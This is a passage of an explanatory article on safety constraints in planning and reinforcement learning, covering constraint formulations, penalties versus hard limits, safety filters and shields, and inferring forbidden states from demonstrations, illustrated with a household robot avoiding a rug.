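# Learned and elicited safety constraints in planning and sequential decision-making

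## What planners do with a safety constraint

In artificial intelligence and robotics, planning means choosing a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. A planner is an algorithm that makes this choice, usually using a model that predicts the effects of each action. Warehouse robots plan routes, robot arms plan motions, and software agents plan the steps of a task such as booking a flight. A safety constraint is a condition that a plan must satisfy even if breaking it would earn more reward, such as staying off the stairs or not spilling a drink. Engineers can build in many such conditions from the start, but others become known only later, through people's behaviour, their answers to questions, sensor readings or an announcement made while the machine is already moving.

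### Planning as a Markov decision process

Suppose a household robot is carrying a cup from the kitchen to the study. The *state* is what the planner needs to know about the present moment, such as where the robot is, whether the cup is full, and whether a door is open. An *action* takes the robot to another state, though not always the intended one, because wheels slip. A *reward* is a number for each state and action. A small negative reward for every second makes short trips score best. The *horizon* is the number of steps over which the planner adds up rewards. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state, so the robot has a next move even after a wheel slips.

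The standard way to write this down is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give it as a tuple:

$$\mathcal{M} = \langle S, A, P, H, r, \gamma, \rho \rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $P(s' \mid s, a)$ the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $H$ the horizon, $r(s,a)$ the reward, $\gamma$ a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and $\rho$ the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Anything in the past that still matters must therefore be part of the state. The planner looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward:

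$$V_r^{\pi}(\rho) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H} \gamma^h\, r(s_h, a_h)\right]$$

A safety constraint shrinks the set of policies the planner may choose from. The problem is feasible if at least one policy satisfies every constraint. If none does, a planner that enforces the constraints cannot return a policy, and somebody has to decide what the robot does instead.

How soon a robot can follow a new rule also depends on when it plans. *Planning Under Uncertainty in Safety-Critical Systems* (Jamgochian, 2024) distinguishes offline planning, which computes a whole policy before the robot moves, from online planning, in which the robot plans from its current state, carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again. An online planner can include a rule that arrives during a task the next time it plans, while an offline policy reflects the old rules until someone recomputes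 it.

### Four forms of constraint

The plainest constraint is a set of states that the robot must never enter, such as the stairwell. With $F$ for this failure set, the condition is

$$s_h \notin F \quad \text{for every step } h.$$

To obey a safety constraint, a planner must do more than refuse the final step into the failure set $F$. A robot rolling towards the stairs too fast to brake is not yet in $F$, but it can no longer stay out. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, therefore use the safe set, the states from which some available behaviour keeps the system out of $F$ permanently. They permit an action only if all its possible outcomes are in the safe set.

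Where a little harm is tolerable, the constraint can be a budget on expected cost. Give each state and action a cost $c$, say one unit for every scuff on the skirting board, and require

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H} \gamma_c^h\, c(s_h, a_h)\right] \le \xi.$$

This formulation is among the most popular in safe reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains policies by trial and error under safety constraints. Wachi and colleagues attribute its popularity to the total cost having the same mathematical structure as the total reward, which lets the same methods work on both. Its weakness is that it limits only the expected cost, so a budget of one scuff per trip allows a robot to make ninety-nine clean trips and a hundred scuffs on the hundredth. That may be acceptable for scuffs, but Oh and colleagues think it is not for catastrophes, and the survey *Physical AI*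 (2026) also warns that an expected budget guarantees nothing about an individual run. Jamgochian subtracts the expected cost of each step from the budget, so later plans must fit within what remains.

A limit on the probability of violation caps the chance that anything goes wrong during the whole run:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\left[\, s_h \in F \text{ for some } h \le H \,\right] \le \delta$$

"At most one delivery in a thousand may involve a spill" limits the chance of any violation over a whole delivery. Such a constraint is hard to optimise directly because it does not break up into a sum over steps. Wachi and colleagues describe the usual workaround, which is to limit the chance of a violation at each step, since the chance of at least one violation cannot exceed the sum of those chances. If a delivery takes a hundred steps, it is enough to keep the chance of a spill at each step to one in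 100,000.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns the same idea into a cost budget. Over $T+1$ steps, each unsafe state has a cost of $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ and each safe state has a cost of $-\delta/(T+1)$. If the expected undiscounted total is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$, and so is the probability of having any. The converse does not hold, because a run in which the robot stands in a forbidden spot for twenty steps counts twenty times in the sum but only once in the probability. The budget can therefore rule out policies that meet the original limit. This is an example of conservatism, which means forbidding behaviour that is in fact safe.

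Some rules concern the order of events. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, imagine a robot that wipes up spilled paint with a cloth and later gets a request to wipe a pale chair. It may use that cloth only after cleaning it. In temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences, one can write

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{soiled} \rightarrow (\neg \text{use} \;\mathbf{W}\; \text{cleaned})),$$

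where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step" and $\mathbf{W}$ means "unless and until". The chair, the cloth and the robot can be in exactly the same positions in a safe run and an unsafe one. The state therefore has to include a record of the cleaning, and the record has to be right. In the example someone interrupts the robot while it is rinsing, and Tsai and colleagues point out that a task log with the entry "cleaned" would not show that the paint is gone.

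### Constraints known only at run time

Such surprises are common in households because the danger often lies in a relation between objects. Near electronics, a robot needs to move a cup of water differently from an empty one. A robot that moves a lamp along a collision-free path can still drag a glass pitcher off the table if the lamp's cord is caught round the pitcher's handle. No designer can list all these combinations in advance. When the robot cannot see which way the cord runs, Tsai and colleagues propose that it look from another viewpoint or ask the user.

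*A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) addresses the same difficulty in tabletop tasks, where the user's instruction may not mention the hazard. The system stores written safety rules, and a separate inspector checks each plan before the robot acts. When the inspector finds a hazard that the rules do not cover, the system adds a rule and plans again. Limits can also change after training for reasons unrelated to the task. *ASAP* (2026) simulates this by adding two new obstacles to a maze at test time and, in another test, tightening a robot's joint limits, as partial damage might.

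A planner can learn a missing constraint by inferring it from data such as demonstrations, corrections or sensor measurements. It can also elicit the constraint from a person, through an explicit statement or an answer to a question. In *Safely Integrating Perception, Planning, and Control for Robust Learning-Based Robot Autonomy*, Chou argues for learning because people find it hard to write a constraint as a function of a robot's state and controls, and more natural to show the task. The demonstrations contain only safe behaviour, so they provide only indirect evidence about danger. If a near-optimal demonstrator did not take a more efficient path that was available, that path presumably violates a constraint.

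Many different constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Someone who always walks around a rug may be protecting it, or may prefer the view from the other side of the room. A planner that respects every candidate constraint is overly conservative. To avoid this, Chou keeps a probability for each candidate and updates it with data from the run. Asking someone "May I cross the rug?" could resolve the uncertainty at once, but it interrupts them, and Jamgochian, writing about robots that learn from experts, notes that querying an expert can be extremely inefficient and expensive.

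### Three places to put the constraint

One way to apply a safety constraint is to put it in the planner's model or optimiser. The engineer deletes the forbidden states, or gives the optimiser the budget as an inequality, so that every plan it produces respects the limit. A weaker variant, which Jamgochian calls a soft constraint, keeps the forbidden states but subtracts a penalty from the reward for entering them. A large enough reward can outweigh that penalty, whereas a plan that violates a hard constraint is infeasible.

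The constraint can also stay outside the model as a formal specification that the plan must satisfy. *VASO* (2026) lists such rules for real robots. One rule for a wheeled robot is $\mathbf{G}(\text{people observed} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\text{stop})$, which means that whenever a person is in view, the robot must stop at the next step. The researchers scored 400 generated plans against such rules. Because the rule is a separate line of text, an engineer can read and change it without modifying the planner.

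Or the planner stays as it is and a safety filter sits between it and the motors. The filter passes an action that is safe and replaces one that is not. The planner behind it is called the nominal planner. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), a filter called a shield enforces temporal-logic rules on a learning system without any access to its inner workings. The convenience has a condition: somebody must supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe when. (Reachability-based filters use such a model to compute the largest possible safe set.)

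The places where a safety constraint can be applied are not sharply separated. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) defines a pre-shield, which removes forbidden actions before the controller chooses, and a post-shield, which replaces a forbidden action after the choice. Both can be built from the same table of permitted actions. A pre-shield is then hard to tell from a constraint in the model, and it differs from a post-shield only in that the restriction is already in place when the controller chooses.

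### Three routes and a rug

For example, a robot can reach the study in 2 minutes by crossing a rug, 3 by passing a desk, or 4 by going round outside. With no constraint it crosses the rug, but the rug then turns out to be forbidden.

If the engineer removes the rug route from the model, the planner compares the 3-minute route past the desk with the 4-minute route outside, and the robot passes the desk. The constraint adds one minute to the trip. If boxes block the desk, the robot goes outside. If the outside door is locked as well, the problem is infeasible and the robot stays in the kitchen.

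If the engineer instead leaves the rug route in but adds a half-minute penalty for using it, that route scores 2.5 minutes and the desk route scores 3, so the robot still crosses the rug. At a one-minute penalty the two routes tie, and only a larger penalty changes the plan. That threshold is the difference in time between the rug route and the next best route, and it doesn't depend on the rug itself. A penalty of 1.5 minutes therefore protects the rug on an ordinary day but fails when boxes block the desk route, because the rug route then scores 3.5 minutes and the route outside takes 4.

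In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that a penalty coefficient in neural network training sets a trade-off rather than the required level, so finding a good coefficient takes trial and error. In their illustration, searching for the coefficient that would leave half of a network's parameters at zero took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can reach that level in one.

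Sometimes no penalty coefficient works. Suppose the rug's owner allows up to 6 units of wear per trip instead of banning the robot from the rug. Crossing the rug causes 10 units of wear, the desk route clips a corner and causes 6, and the outside route causes none, so the best permitted route is the desk. If each unit of wear carries a penalty of $c$ minutes, the routes score $2 + 10c$, $3 + 6c$ and $4$. The desk beats the rug only when $c$ is above 1/4, and beats the outside route only when $c$ is below 1/6. No value does both, so the robot either breaks the limit or takes the long way round. Ramirez and colleagues prove a continuous version of this, in which every coefficient puts the solution at one end of an interval while the correct answer lies inside it. They think penalties may still suit a soft preference or one objective among several, but the rug rule is neither of these if the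 owner meant "never".

The filter gives the oddest result, a 5-minute trip that is longer than any of the three routes. The nominal planner still ranks the rug route first, so the robot heads for the rug, and the filter stops it at the edge after one minute. The robot then takes a minute to go back and 3 minutes to take the route past the desk. This assumes that the planner rules out the rug route after the stop. If it doesn't, it will propose the rug again and the filter will stop the robot again, a pattern that Oh and colleagues call "chattering" and that earlier studies of filtered control systems have reported.

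The robot lost two minutes because the restriction reached the planner after the robot had started along its route. If the owner had announced the ban just as the robot reached the rug, a planner with the constraint in its model would also have turned round and taken 5 minutes. A filter that screened the routes before the robot left the kitchen would have produced the 3-minute trip. Placing the constraint in a filter makes it likely, but not inevitable, that the restriction will arrive too late.

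In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) used five simulated systems to compare controllers trained with a safety shield against controllers given one only after training. Larger penalties during training made the controllers safer but did not guarantee safety. In a cruise-control task, where a car must follow another as closely as possible without crashing, the average cost was 11,371 when the shield was added after training and 6,912, or 39.2% lower, when it was in place from the start. They suggest that a controller trained without the shield may have settled on an unsafe strategy, which the shield then keeps overriding. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) reports that when a robot's policy is trained on demonstrations, a safety filter's corrections can push the robot into states the demonstrations never covered, where the policy becomes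 unreliable and the task fails.

An ordinary safety filter makes the smallest correction that is safe now, even if it leads to larger ones later. One fix, in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026), is to add a learned estimate of future corrections without changing the hard safety condition. In a simulated obstacle-avoidance task with 100 new starting conditions, this cut the average total correction, measured as squared deviation from the nominal command, by about half.

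The other repair is to train the policy with the filter already running. Oh and colleagues prove that if the filter is perfect, meaning that it intervenes only when an action would leave the safe set, a policy trained this way can get arbitrarily close to the performance of the best policy that never violates the constraint. Real filters are approximations, but in two simulated driving tasks the stricter version of their filter allowed no violations during training, and the final policies scored as well as unfiltered ones or better. The same filter works for any task, as long as the system's dynamics and the failure set stay the same. Banning a robot from the rug after training changes the failure set. An updated filter can still keep the robot off the rug, but the policy was trained when the rug was allowed, so the robot may keep heading for it until someone retrains the policy or lets it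 replan.

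## Inferring forbidden states from demonstrations

An airspace manager gives each aircraft a block of sky for a set period and moves the blocks that overlap. *Learning Constraints via Demonstration for Safe Planning* (Kuter, Levine and colleagues, 2007) describes software that learns altitude limits from a record of an expert doing this job. It stores the lowest and highest values that the expert chose for each property. If the expert sets the bottom of a fighter's block at 34,000 feet and later at 25,000, the permitted range for the bottom becomes 25,000 to 34,000 feet. Several planners then propose parts of a plan. A separate safety checker applies the combined plan to a model of the airspace and reports each violation with a severity between 0 and 1. The planners repair the plan until the violations are gone or tolerable.

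A short record makes such limits too tight. In one example, the true range is 25,000 to 40,000 feet, but the expert's first five altitudes lie between 25,278 and 37,321, so the software would forbid almost 2,700 feet of safe altitudes at the top. A Bayesian version starts from the expert's rough estimate of typical limits and updates it with each altitude in the record. It then gives the planners a limit that is at least as strict as the true one with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero gives the original rule.

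Rebguns, Green and colleagues (2008), in *Inferring and Applying Safety Constraints to Guide an Ensemble of Planners*, used the Bayesian version in a system of three planners that learned from a single demonstration. When a plan broke a limit, the checker removed the suspect steps in every combination to calculate how much each had contributed, then sent the result to the planners. Over five test cases, agreement between the system and the expert on which blocks to move was 0.429 with the constraint component and 0.375 without it, where 1 is complete agreement. This was a small gain, from 27 shared moves to 30. In a separate comparison, the whole system scored 92% and twelve human novices averaged 90.6%, but this does not isolate the effect of the constraints.

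Rebguns and colleagues concede that the learned limits reflect the expert's behaviour and may not be the true ones. An altitude missing from the record may be dangerous, or the expert may have had no reason to use it. To tell these cases apart, a learner must predict what the expert would have done if nothing had been forbidden.

### Maximum likelihood constraint inference

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make that prediction from a reward function, which they assume is known. Their learner starts with a nominal MDP, a model of the task that lacks the unknown constraints. It assumes a demonstrator who favours trajectories with high reward but does not always choose the best one. If every action has a certain outcome, a trajectory $\xi$ with total reward $R(\xi)$ has probability

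$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\text{feasible } \xi'} e^{\beta R(\xi')}.$$

$\beta$ describes how closely the demonstrator follows the reward. At $\beta = 0$ the demonstrator chooses a trajectory at random, and as $\beta$ grows the probability of choosing the best trajectory approaches 1. Scobee and Sastry drop $\beta$ from the notation by assuming the reward already has the right scale.

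Take the household robot's three routes to the study, with reward equal to minus the minutes: $-2$ for the rug, $-3$ for the desk and $-4$ for outside. Suppose the robot watches a person make the same trip, and the person passes the desk every time. The model gives these probabilities for a single run:

| Forbidden routes | Rug | Desk | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
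| Rug | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Rug and outside | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With no constraint, the model predicts a path across the rug in two runs out of three. Ten runs in a row past the desk would then have a probability below one in a million. If the rug is forbidden, that probability rises to about 4%.

In the MDP, a constraint is a set of state-action pairs, and the learner imposes it by removing those actions from the corresponding states. A constraint can forbid a single state, an action everywhere, or any state-action pair with a particular feature, such as "on a soft surface". Scobee and Sastry use the term for physical limits as well as prohibitions. In their example, a general model of cars allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s², while one particular car on one road never exceeds 100 km/h, because of the law, or 4 m/s², because of its engine. The demonstrations don't show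 which limit is legal and which is physical, so a robot with a stronger engine that learned from them would treat the weaker car's acceleration limit as a rule.

Deleting actions can create dead ends. If the learner forbids the rug, a robot on the rug has no permitted action left. Suppose the robot cannot turn round in a narrow passage that leads only to the rug. Entering the passage then commits the robot to a violation, so the learner deletes that action too. This may leave the previous state without actions, so the learner repeats the step until no permitted action leads to a dead end.

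The learner chooses the constraint that makes the demonstrations most likely. For $N$ independent demonstrations that all respect a constraint set $C$, the likelihood is the product of their exponentiated rewards divided by $Z(C)^N$, where $Z(C)$ sums only over trajectories that $C$ allows. The rewards of the demonstrations are fixed, so the learner can raise the likelihood only by making $Z(C)$ smaller. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability from the nominal model without excluding any demonstration. In the example, forbidding the desk would exclude the demonstrations, so the learner forbids the rug, which removes a probability of 0.665, rather than the outside route, which removes 0.090.

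To find these amounts in a larger MDP, the algorithm computes the share of trajectories that meet each state, action or feature at least once. A trajectory that crosses a cell five times counts once, because forbidding the cell removes that trajectory only once. Finding the best combination of constraints is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast method for every case, so the learner adds the best single constraint, recalculates and repeats. After two choices, it has removed at least 75% of the probability that the best pair would. This guarantee falls towards 63% as the number of constraints grows.

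### When to stop forbidding things

Once the learner has forbidden the rug, the outside route is the only candidate left to forbid. Forbidding it raises the desk route's probability from 0.731 to 1, even though nobody has banned the outside route. Removing a trajectory that no demonstration used never lowers the likelihood of the demonstrations, and raises it whenever that trajectory had some probability. If the learner kept adding constraints, it would forbid everything it had not seen someone do, and the robot could only repeat its demonstrations.

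Scobee and Sastry therefore stop adding constraints when the next one would improve the fit too little. They measure fit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's trajectory probabilities match the observed frequencies. They prefer it to the likelihood because the likelihood of a data set shrinks with every extra demonstration, even when each one is equally probable. If all the demonstrations follow one route, the divergence is minus the natural logarithm of that route's probability. It is 1.41 for the original model, 0.31 with the rug forbidden, and 0 with the outside route forbidden too.

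With the improvement threshold of 0.1 used in their experiments, the learner would forbid the outside route, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would not. The smaller threshold is fairly reasonable if the assumption about the demonstrator is correct, since a person who was free to go outside should have done so in about a quarter of the runs. But a person who reliably takes the quickest permitted route would never go outside, and the learner would wrongly infer from this consistency that going outside is forbidden.

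In simulation, Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a 9-by-9 grid in which an agent travels from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right by short paths. From 100 demonstrations, the method inferred feature, action and state constraints, all of which were in the true set. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading right would rarely make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence of a ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions fitted the data closely, but many of the inferred constraints were false.

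They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot-square cells. The reward came from earlier recordings of people crossing the same space when it was empty. The learner marked cells of the obstacle in the middle as forbidden, along with three empty cells. It missed some of the obstacle's cells, but the ones it marked made the others unlikely to be visited, which is enough for predicting where these people would walk. A robot with a different start and goal could still plan a path through one of the missed cells. Lowering the threshold to include them could also add more false constraints.

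### Keeping every constraint that fits

A person who always takes the quickest permitted route behaves the same way whether the owner has forbidden only the rug or both the rug and the outside route. This ambiguity is called the identifiability problem, and often infinitely many constraints fit the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry's learner returns one of them. The alternative is to keep them all and account for the uncertainty when planning.

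This approach relies on trajectories that a competent demonstrator did not take even though they score better on the task's objective. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2019) sample these trajectories from those that obey all the known limits. They then look for a map in which every cell on a demonstration is safe and every sampled trajectory crosses at least one unsafe cell. For the trip to the study, this shows that something on the rug route is forbidden, but not which part of the rug.

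In 2020 Chou, Ozay and Berenson, in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, replaced the sampled trajectories with a test of local optimality, which asks whether small changes to a path could have made it cheaper. Let $c(\xi)$ be the cost of a path and let $g(\xi, \theta) \le 0$ be the unknown constraint, with parameters $\theta$ such as the positions of an obstacle's sides. Leaving out the terms for known constraints, a locally optimal path satisfies

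$$\nabla c(\xi) + \lambda^{\top} \nabla g(\xi,\theta) = 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda \odot g(\xi,\theta) = 0,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker, or KKT, conditions. The multiplier $\lambda$ can be positive only where the path touches the constraint. Where the path stays clear, small changes must be unable to reduce the cost. So if a demonstrated path would get shorter by moving slightly to the left, and no known limit prevents that, there must be an obstacle immediately to its left.

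Any $\theta$ for which suitable multipliers exist could explain the demonstrations. To find every such $\theta$, Chou and colleagues describe the forbidden region as a union of boxes. An optimiser finds the largest block of parameter values that all pass this test, removes it from the search, and repeats until no passing values remain. They prove that the procedure covers every consistent constraint if it finishes, and that it finishes in finite time for unions of boxes.

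The belief over constraints is the prior probability limited to this consistent set and rescaled to sum to one. A demonstration eliminates the constraints that cannot explain it and leaves the relative odds of the rest unchanged. The maximum likelihood method, by contrast, favours the larger of two constraints when both fit. The planner then minimises cost subject to

$$\Pr(\text{plan is safe}) = \int_{\{\theta \,:\, \text{plan satisfies } \theta\}} b(\theta)\, d\theta \;\ge\; 1 - \varepsilon,$$

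where $b$ is the belief. This is hard to solve exactly, so Chou and colleagues add up the probability over a limited number of boxes. They prove that any plan they find this way meets the required safety probability, though a cheaper plan may exist. For nonlinear problems they often have to work with a random sample of constraints instead, and then the guarantee lapses.

In the three-route example, a prior might assign equal probability to "rug only" and "rug and outside". The robot then takes the desk route because it is certainly safe. If boxes block the desk, the best remaining route is outside, which is safe with probability 0.5. A planner that requires a 0.9 probability of safety has no feasible plan, while one that accepts 0.5 goes outside.

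The robot can also revise its belief as it moves. After each observation, the planner discards the constraints that the observation rules out, and it plans again if the current plan no longer looks safe or efficient enough. It can prepare alternatives for some of these cases in advance. Chou and colleagues use bump sensors, laser scans and torque measurements, which work for detecting obstacles and the robot's own physical limits. A look through the door may show whether something blocks the outside path, but no sensor in their system would reveal whether the owner minds.

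Planning with the belief led to fewer constraint violations in one simulation, where a quadrotor drone carried a load of unknown weight past an obstacle of uncertain size after a single demonstration. It had to arrive within 30 steps, and no plan could do that while satisfying every constraint consistent with the demonstration. The belief-based planner averaged 0.54 violations per run. A planner that sampled constraints and enforced them until the problem became infeasible averaged 1.30, and an optimistic one that avoided little beyond the states known to be unsafe averaged 9.10. The belief-based planner calculated a 69.10% chance that a run would be free of violations, and 69.05% of 500,000 trials were. The true constraints in this test were drawn from the belief, so the match supports the planner's calculation but cannot show that a belief learned from real demonstrations would be accurate.

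In a simulated maze with five demonstrations, the belief-based planner flew a quadrotor that could see two metres ahead with an average control cost of 1.28. A planner that respected every possible constraint had a cost of 6.29, nearly five times as much. The optimistic planner averaged 5.51 because it explored a probable dead end. The belief-based planner also had to keep enough distance to brake before any possible obstacle, so here it gained efficiency without accepting collisions.

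In the third test, a robot arm had to reach around a shelf. With two demonstrations, the arm's joints moved 8.19 radians in total, compared with 18.24 for a planner that had no demonstrations and did not assume obstacles were boxes, and 143.31 for an optimistic planner. The arm hit a box that was not in its model. No single box was consistent with both the demonstrations and the collision, so the system switched to two boxes and replanned. Such revisions can be slow when the system knows only that some point on the arm collided. A collision represented by 300 candidate points took 30 minutes to process, whereas a laser scan with 30,000 points took 1.4 seconds because each point is known to be free or blocked.

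### When the reward is wrong

Suppose the person passes the desk because they like the view from the window there, and nobody has banned the rug. If the reward is still minus the number of minutes taken, the maximum likelihood learner forbids the rug exactly as before. Chou and colleagues' reasoning fails in the same way, since the rug route takes fewer minutes and the person did not take it. More demonstrations make this worse by increasing confidence in the same mistake.

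The scale of the reward also matters. Measuring the trip in units of twenty seconds changes the rewards to $-6$, $-9$ and $-12$, which has the same effect as setting $\beta$ to 3. With the rug forbidden, the desk route then has a probability of 0.953, and forbidding the outside route would reduce the divergence by only 0.05. Because this is below the threshold of 0.1, the learner stops and leaves the outside route open, even though only the assumption about how precisely people optimise has changed.

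One remedy, suggested by Scobee and Sastry's walking experiment, is to learn the reward from behaviour recorded before the constraint existed. That would have revealed the window's influence on the person's route, provided someone had recorded their trips before any question about the rug arose. In an appendix, Chou and colleagues add unknown cost-function weights to the KKT conditions, so the learner can keep every combination of preference and constraint that fits the demonstrations. This avoids a false conclusion about the rug but may leave the robot unable to determine whether it can cross.

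Demonstrations of different tasks can distinguish between the explanations. If the person also walks round the rug on the way to the sofa, where the detour offers no view, a ban becomes more plausible. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a formulation in which each task has its own known reward and all tasks share one constraint. The method in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) does not assume that all experts want the same thing. It infers the shared constraints together with each expert's preferences.

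A system can also do without a reward if someone labels what counts as a violation. *Learning Soft Driving Constraints from Vectorized Scene Embeddings while Imitating Expert Trajectories* (Saeidi Mobarakeh, Khamidehi et al., 2024) trains a network to give low scores to trajectories that collide, and uses these scores to help rank a driving planner's candidates. On recordings from road intersections, this cut the collision rate from 29.6% to 22.9%. Engineers had defined the violation in advance, so the network only had to learn to recognise collisions. A learner watching someone avoid a rug, by contrast, has to discover that there is a rule.

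### Imperfect demonstrators

Scobee and Sastry's learner cannot infer a constraint if even one demonstration violates it. If a person avoids a rug on ninety-nine trips but steps on it once, the learner cannot infer that the rug is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this limitation and suggest relaxing the requirement in later work.

Their formula also assumes that each action has a predictable outcome, but some apparent errors are bad luck. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to random outcomes by letting the demonstrator accept a small probability of entering a forbidden state at each step. Someone who walks along the edge of the rug and occasionally slips onto it can still count as obeying the rule. The learner estimates the person's risk tolerance as the lowest limit consistent with the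 demonstrations.

Chou and colleagues allow for some inefficiency instead. In their 2019 paper, they assume that a demonstration costs at most $1+\delta$ times as much as the best safe trajectory, so only alternatives that cost less than the demonstration's cost divided by $1+\delta$ must be unsafe. If the person's trips past the desk may be up to 25% longer than necessary, every route under 2.4 minutes is suspect, including the rug route. At 50%, the cut-off is 2 minutes, and the trips provide no evidence against the rug. The 2020 method tolerates small departures from the KKT conditions. The results with human demonstrations are encouraging but limited to one task. After people gave the arm suboptimal demonstrations in virtual reality, it completed the shelf task with a cost of 7.78 radians, close to the 8.19 it needed after synthetic demonstrations.

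Bad demonstrations can even be useful if someone identifies them as bad. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, ask a person to sort demonstrations into ranked groups, such as good, bad and very bad. If $\bar R_i$ is the average reward per step of demonstration $i$, multiplied by a constant, the probability that $i$ ranks above $j$ is

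$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\bar R_i - m}}{e^{\bar R_i - m} + e^{\bar R_j}}.$$

The margin $m$ reflects how much better one group is than another. A larger $m$ makes the learner place the two groups further apart by adjusting the penalties for the features that distinguish them. This lets it separate a serious violation from a slight one. The method also saves computation, because the learner only compares existing demonstrations and does not need to train a new policy for every candidate constraint.

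In two simulated running tasks, Papadimitriou and Brown hid a boundary the robot was not supposed to cross. For a two-legged runner with the boundary at position 8, their method located it with a mean squared error of 0.073, against 69.74 for an existing inverse constraint learning method, which tended to place the boundary near the start. For a four-legged runner, the errors were 0.20 and 103.37. Their method took about a sixth of the existing method's time in the first task and a seventh in the second. However, the comparison was uneven because their method received 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations with labels, while the existing method received 200 demonstrations presented as good, some of which crossed the boundary. Bad demonstrations do little harm in a simulator, but a real robot may have to crash to provide them. The method also returns penalties, so a planner that uses them directly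 could still cross the boundary for a large enough reward.

### Regions that nobody visited

Demonstrations reveal a constraint only where it changes what people do. McPherson and colleagues gave their learner 100 simulated demonstrations on a grid where one move in ten slipped in a random direction. The first five constraints it inferred were all true. By then such evidence had run out, because the remaining true constraints lay outside the area the demonstrations covered. The sixth constraint it inferred was a false one on the edge of that area.

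Even perfect demonstrations leave it ambiguous which states are forbidden. Qadri and colleagues consider a driver who crosses a forest without hitting a tree. The driver avoids the trees, which make up the failure set, but also avoids every state from which hitting a tree is inevitable. Forbidding those states as well as the trees does not change the best safe driving, so safe demonstrations cannot distinguish the failure set from this larger set. They prove that, under idealised conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers the larger set, known as the backward reachable tube.

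This is convenient for a planner controlling the same car, because it receives the dead ends along with the obstacles. Scobee and Sastry have to compute the dead ends by repeated deletion. Problems arise when the constraint is applied to another vehicle. A lorry with weaker brakes needs more room than the learned set allows and may hit a tree while obeying it, and a car with better brakes would have to avoid places where it could still stop.

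Much recent work uses inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which represents the constraint with a neural network and does not need an exact model of the system. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a version that alternates between two steps. The first trains a policy to maximize the known reward under the current constraint. The second trains a classifier to separate the states this policy visits from those the expert visits, and the classifier becomes the new constraint. If the policy crosses the rug and the expert never does, the rug becomes forbidden and the policy has to find another route.

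Comparing the learner's policy with the expert's requires running it, which may be dangerous before the learner knows the constraint. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, point out that even versions that learn from a fixed data set rely on recordings of policies that may have broken the constraint. Their method learns a model of the system's movements from safe demonstrations alone. It uses this model to generate nearby trajectories that would have earned more reward, and treats them as evidence of what is forbidden without carrying them out. It combines this evidence with an approximate form of the KKT conditions. In simulated control tasks, it recovered constraints more accurately and produced safer behaviour than existing methods that learn from fixed data sets. It still needs a reward, and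 because the generated trajectories stay close to the demonstrations, the constraint remains unknown far from them.

The learner can also ask for a more useful demonstration. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly chooses a new start and goal so that the next demonstration will reduce its uncertainty about the constraint. For the trip to the study, the most informative start is one from which the outside route would be quicker than the desk route, such as a spot just inside the outside door. If the person goes out through the door, the outside route is allowed. If they walk back through the house and past the desk, the robot has its first evidence that the outside route is forbidden.

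## A household robot that asks which side effects are allowed

Asking the owner can quickly settle what demonstrations leave unclear, but a robot that asked about everything it might touch would soon annoy its owner. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, work out which questions are worth asking. In their example, a user tells a robot to turn off a switch as quickly as is safely possible. The quickest route crosses a carpet and dirties it. The other routes go through a closed inner door, and on two of them the robot also has to push a box aside. The user knows whether the boxes contain anything fragile, but the robot does not.

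### Free, locked and unknown features

The robot describes the world by features, such as its own position, how clean the carpet is, where each box is and whether each door is open. A state is one combination of their values. The robot sorts the features into free ones, which it knows it may change, locked ones, which it knows it must never change, and unknown ones. Here, its position and the switch are free, while the carpet, the boxes and the doors are unknown because the user has not mentioned them.

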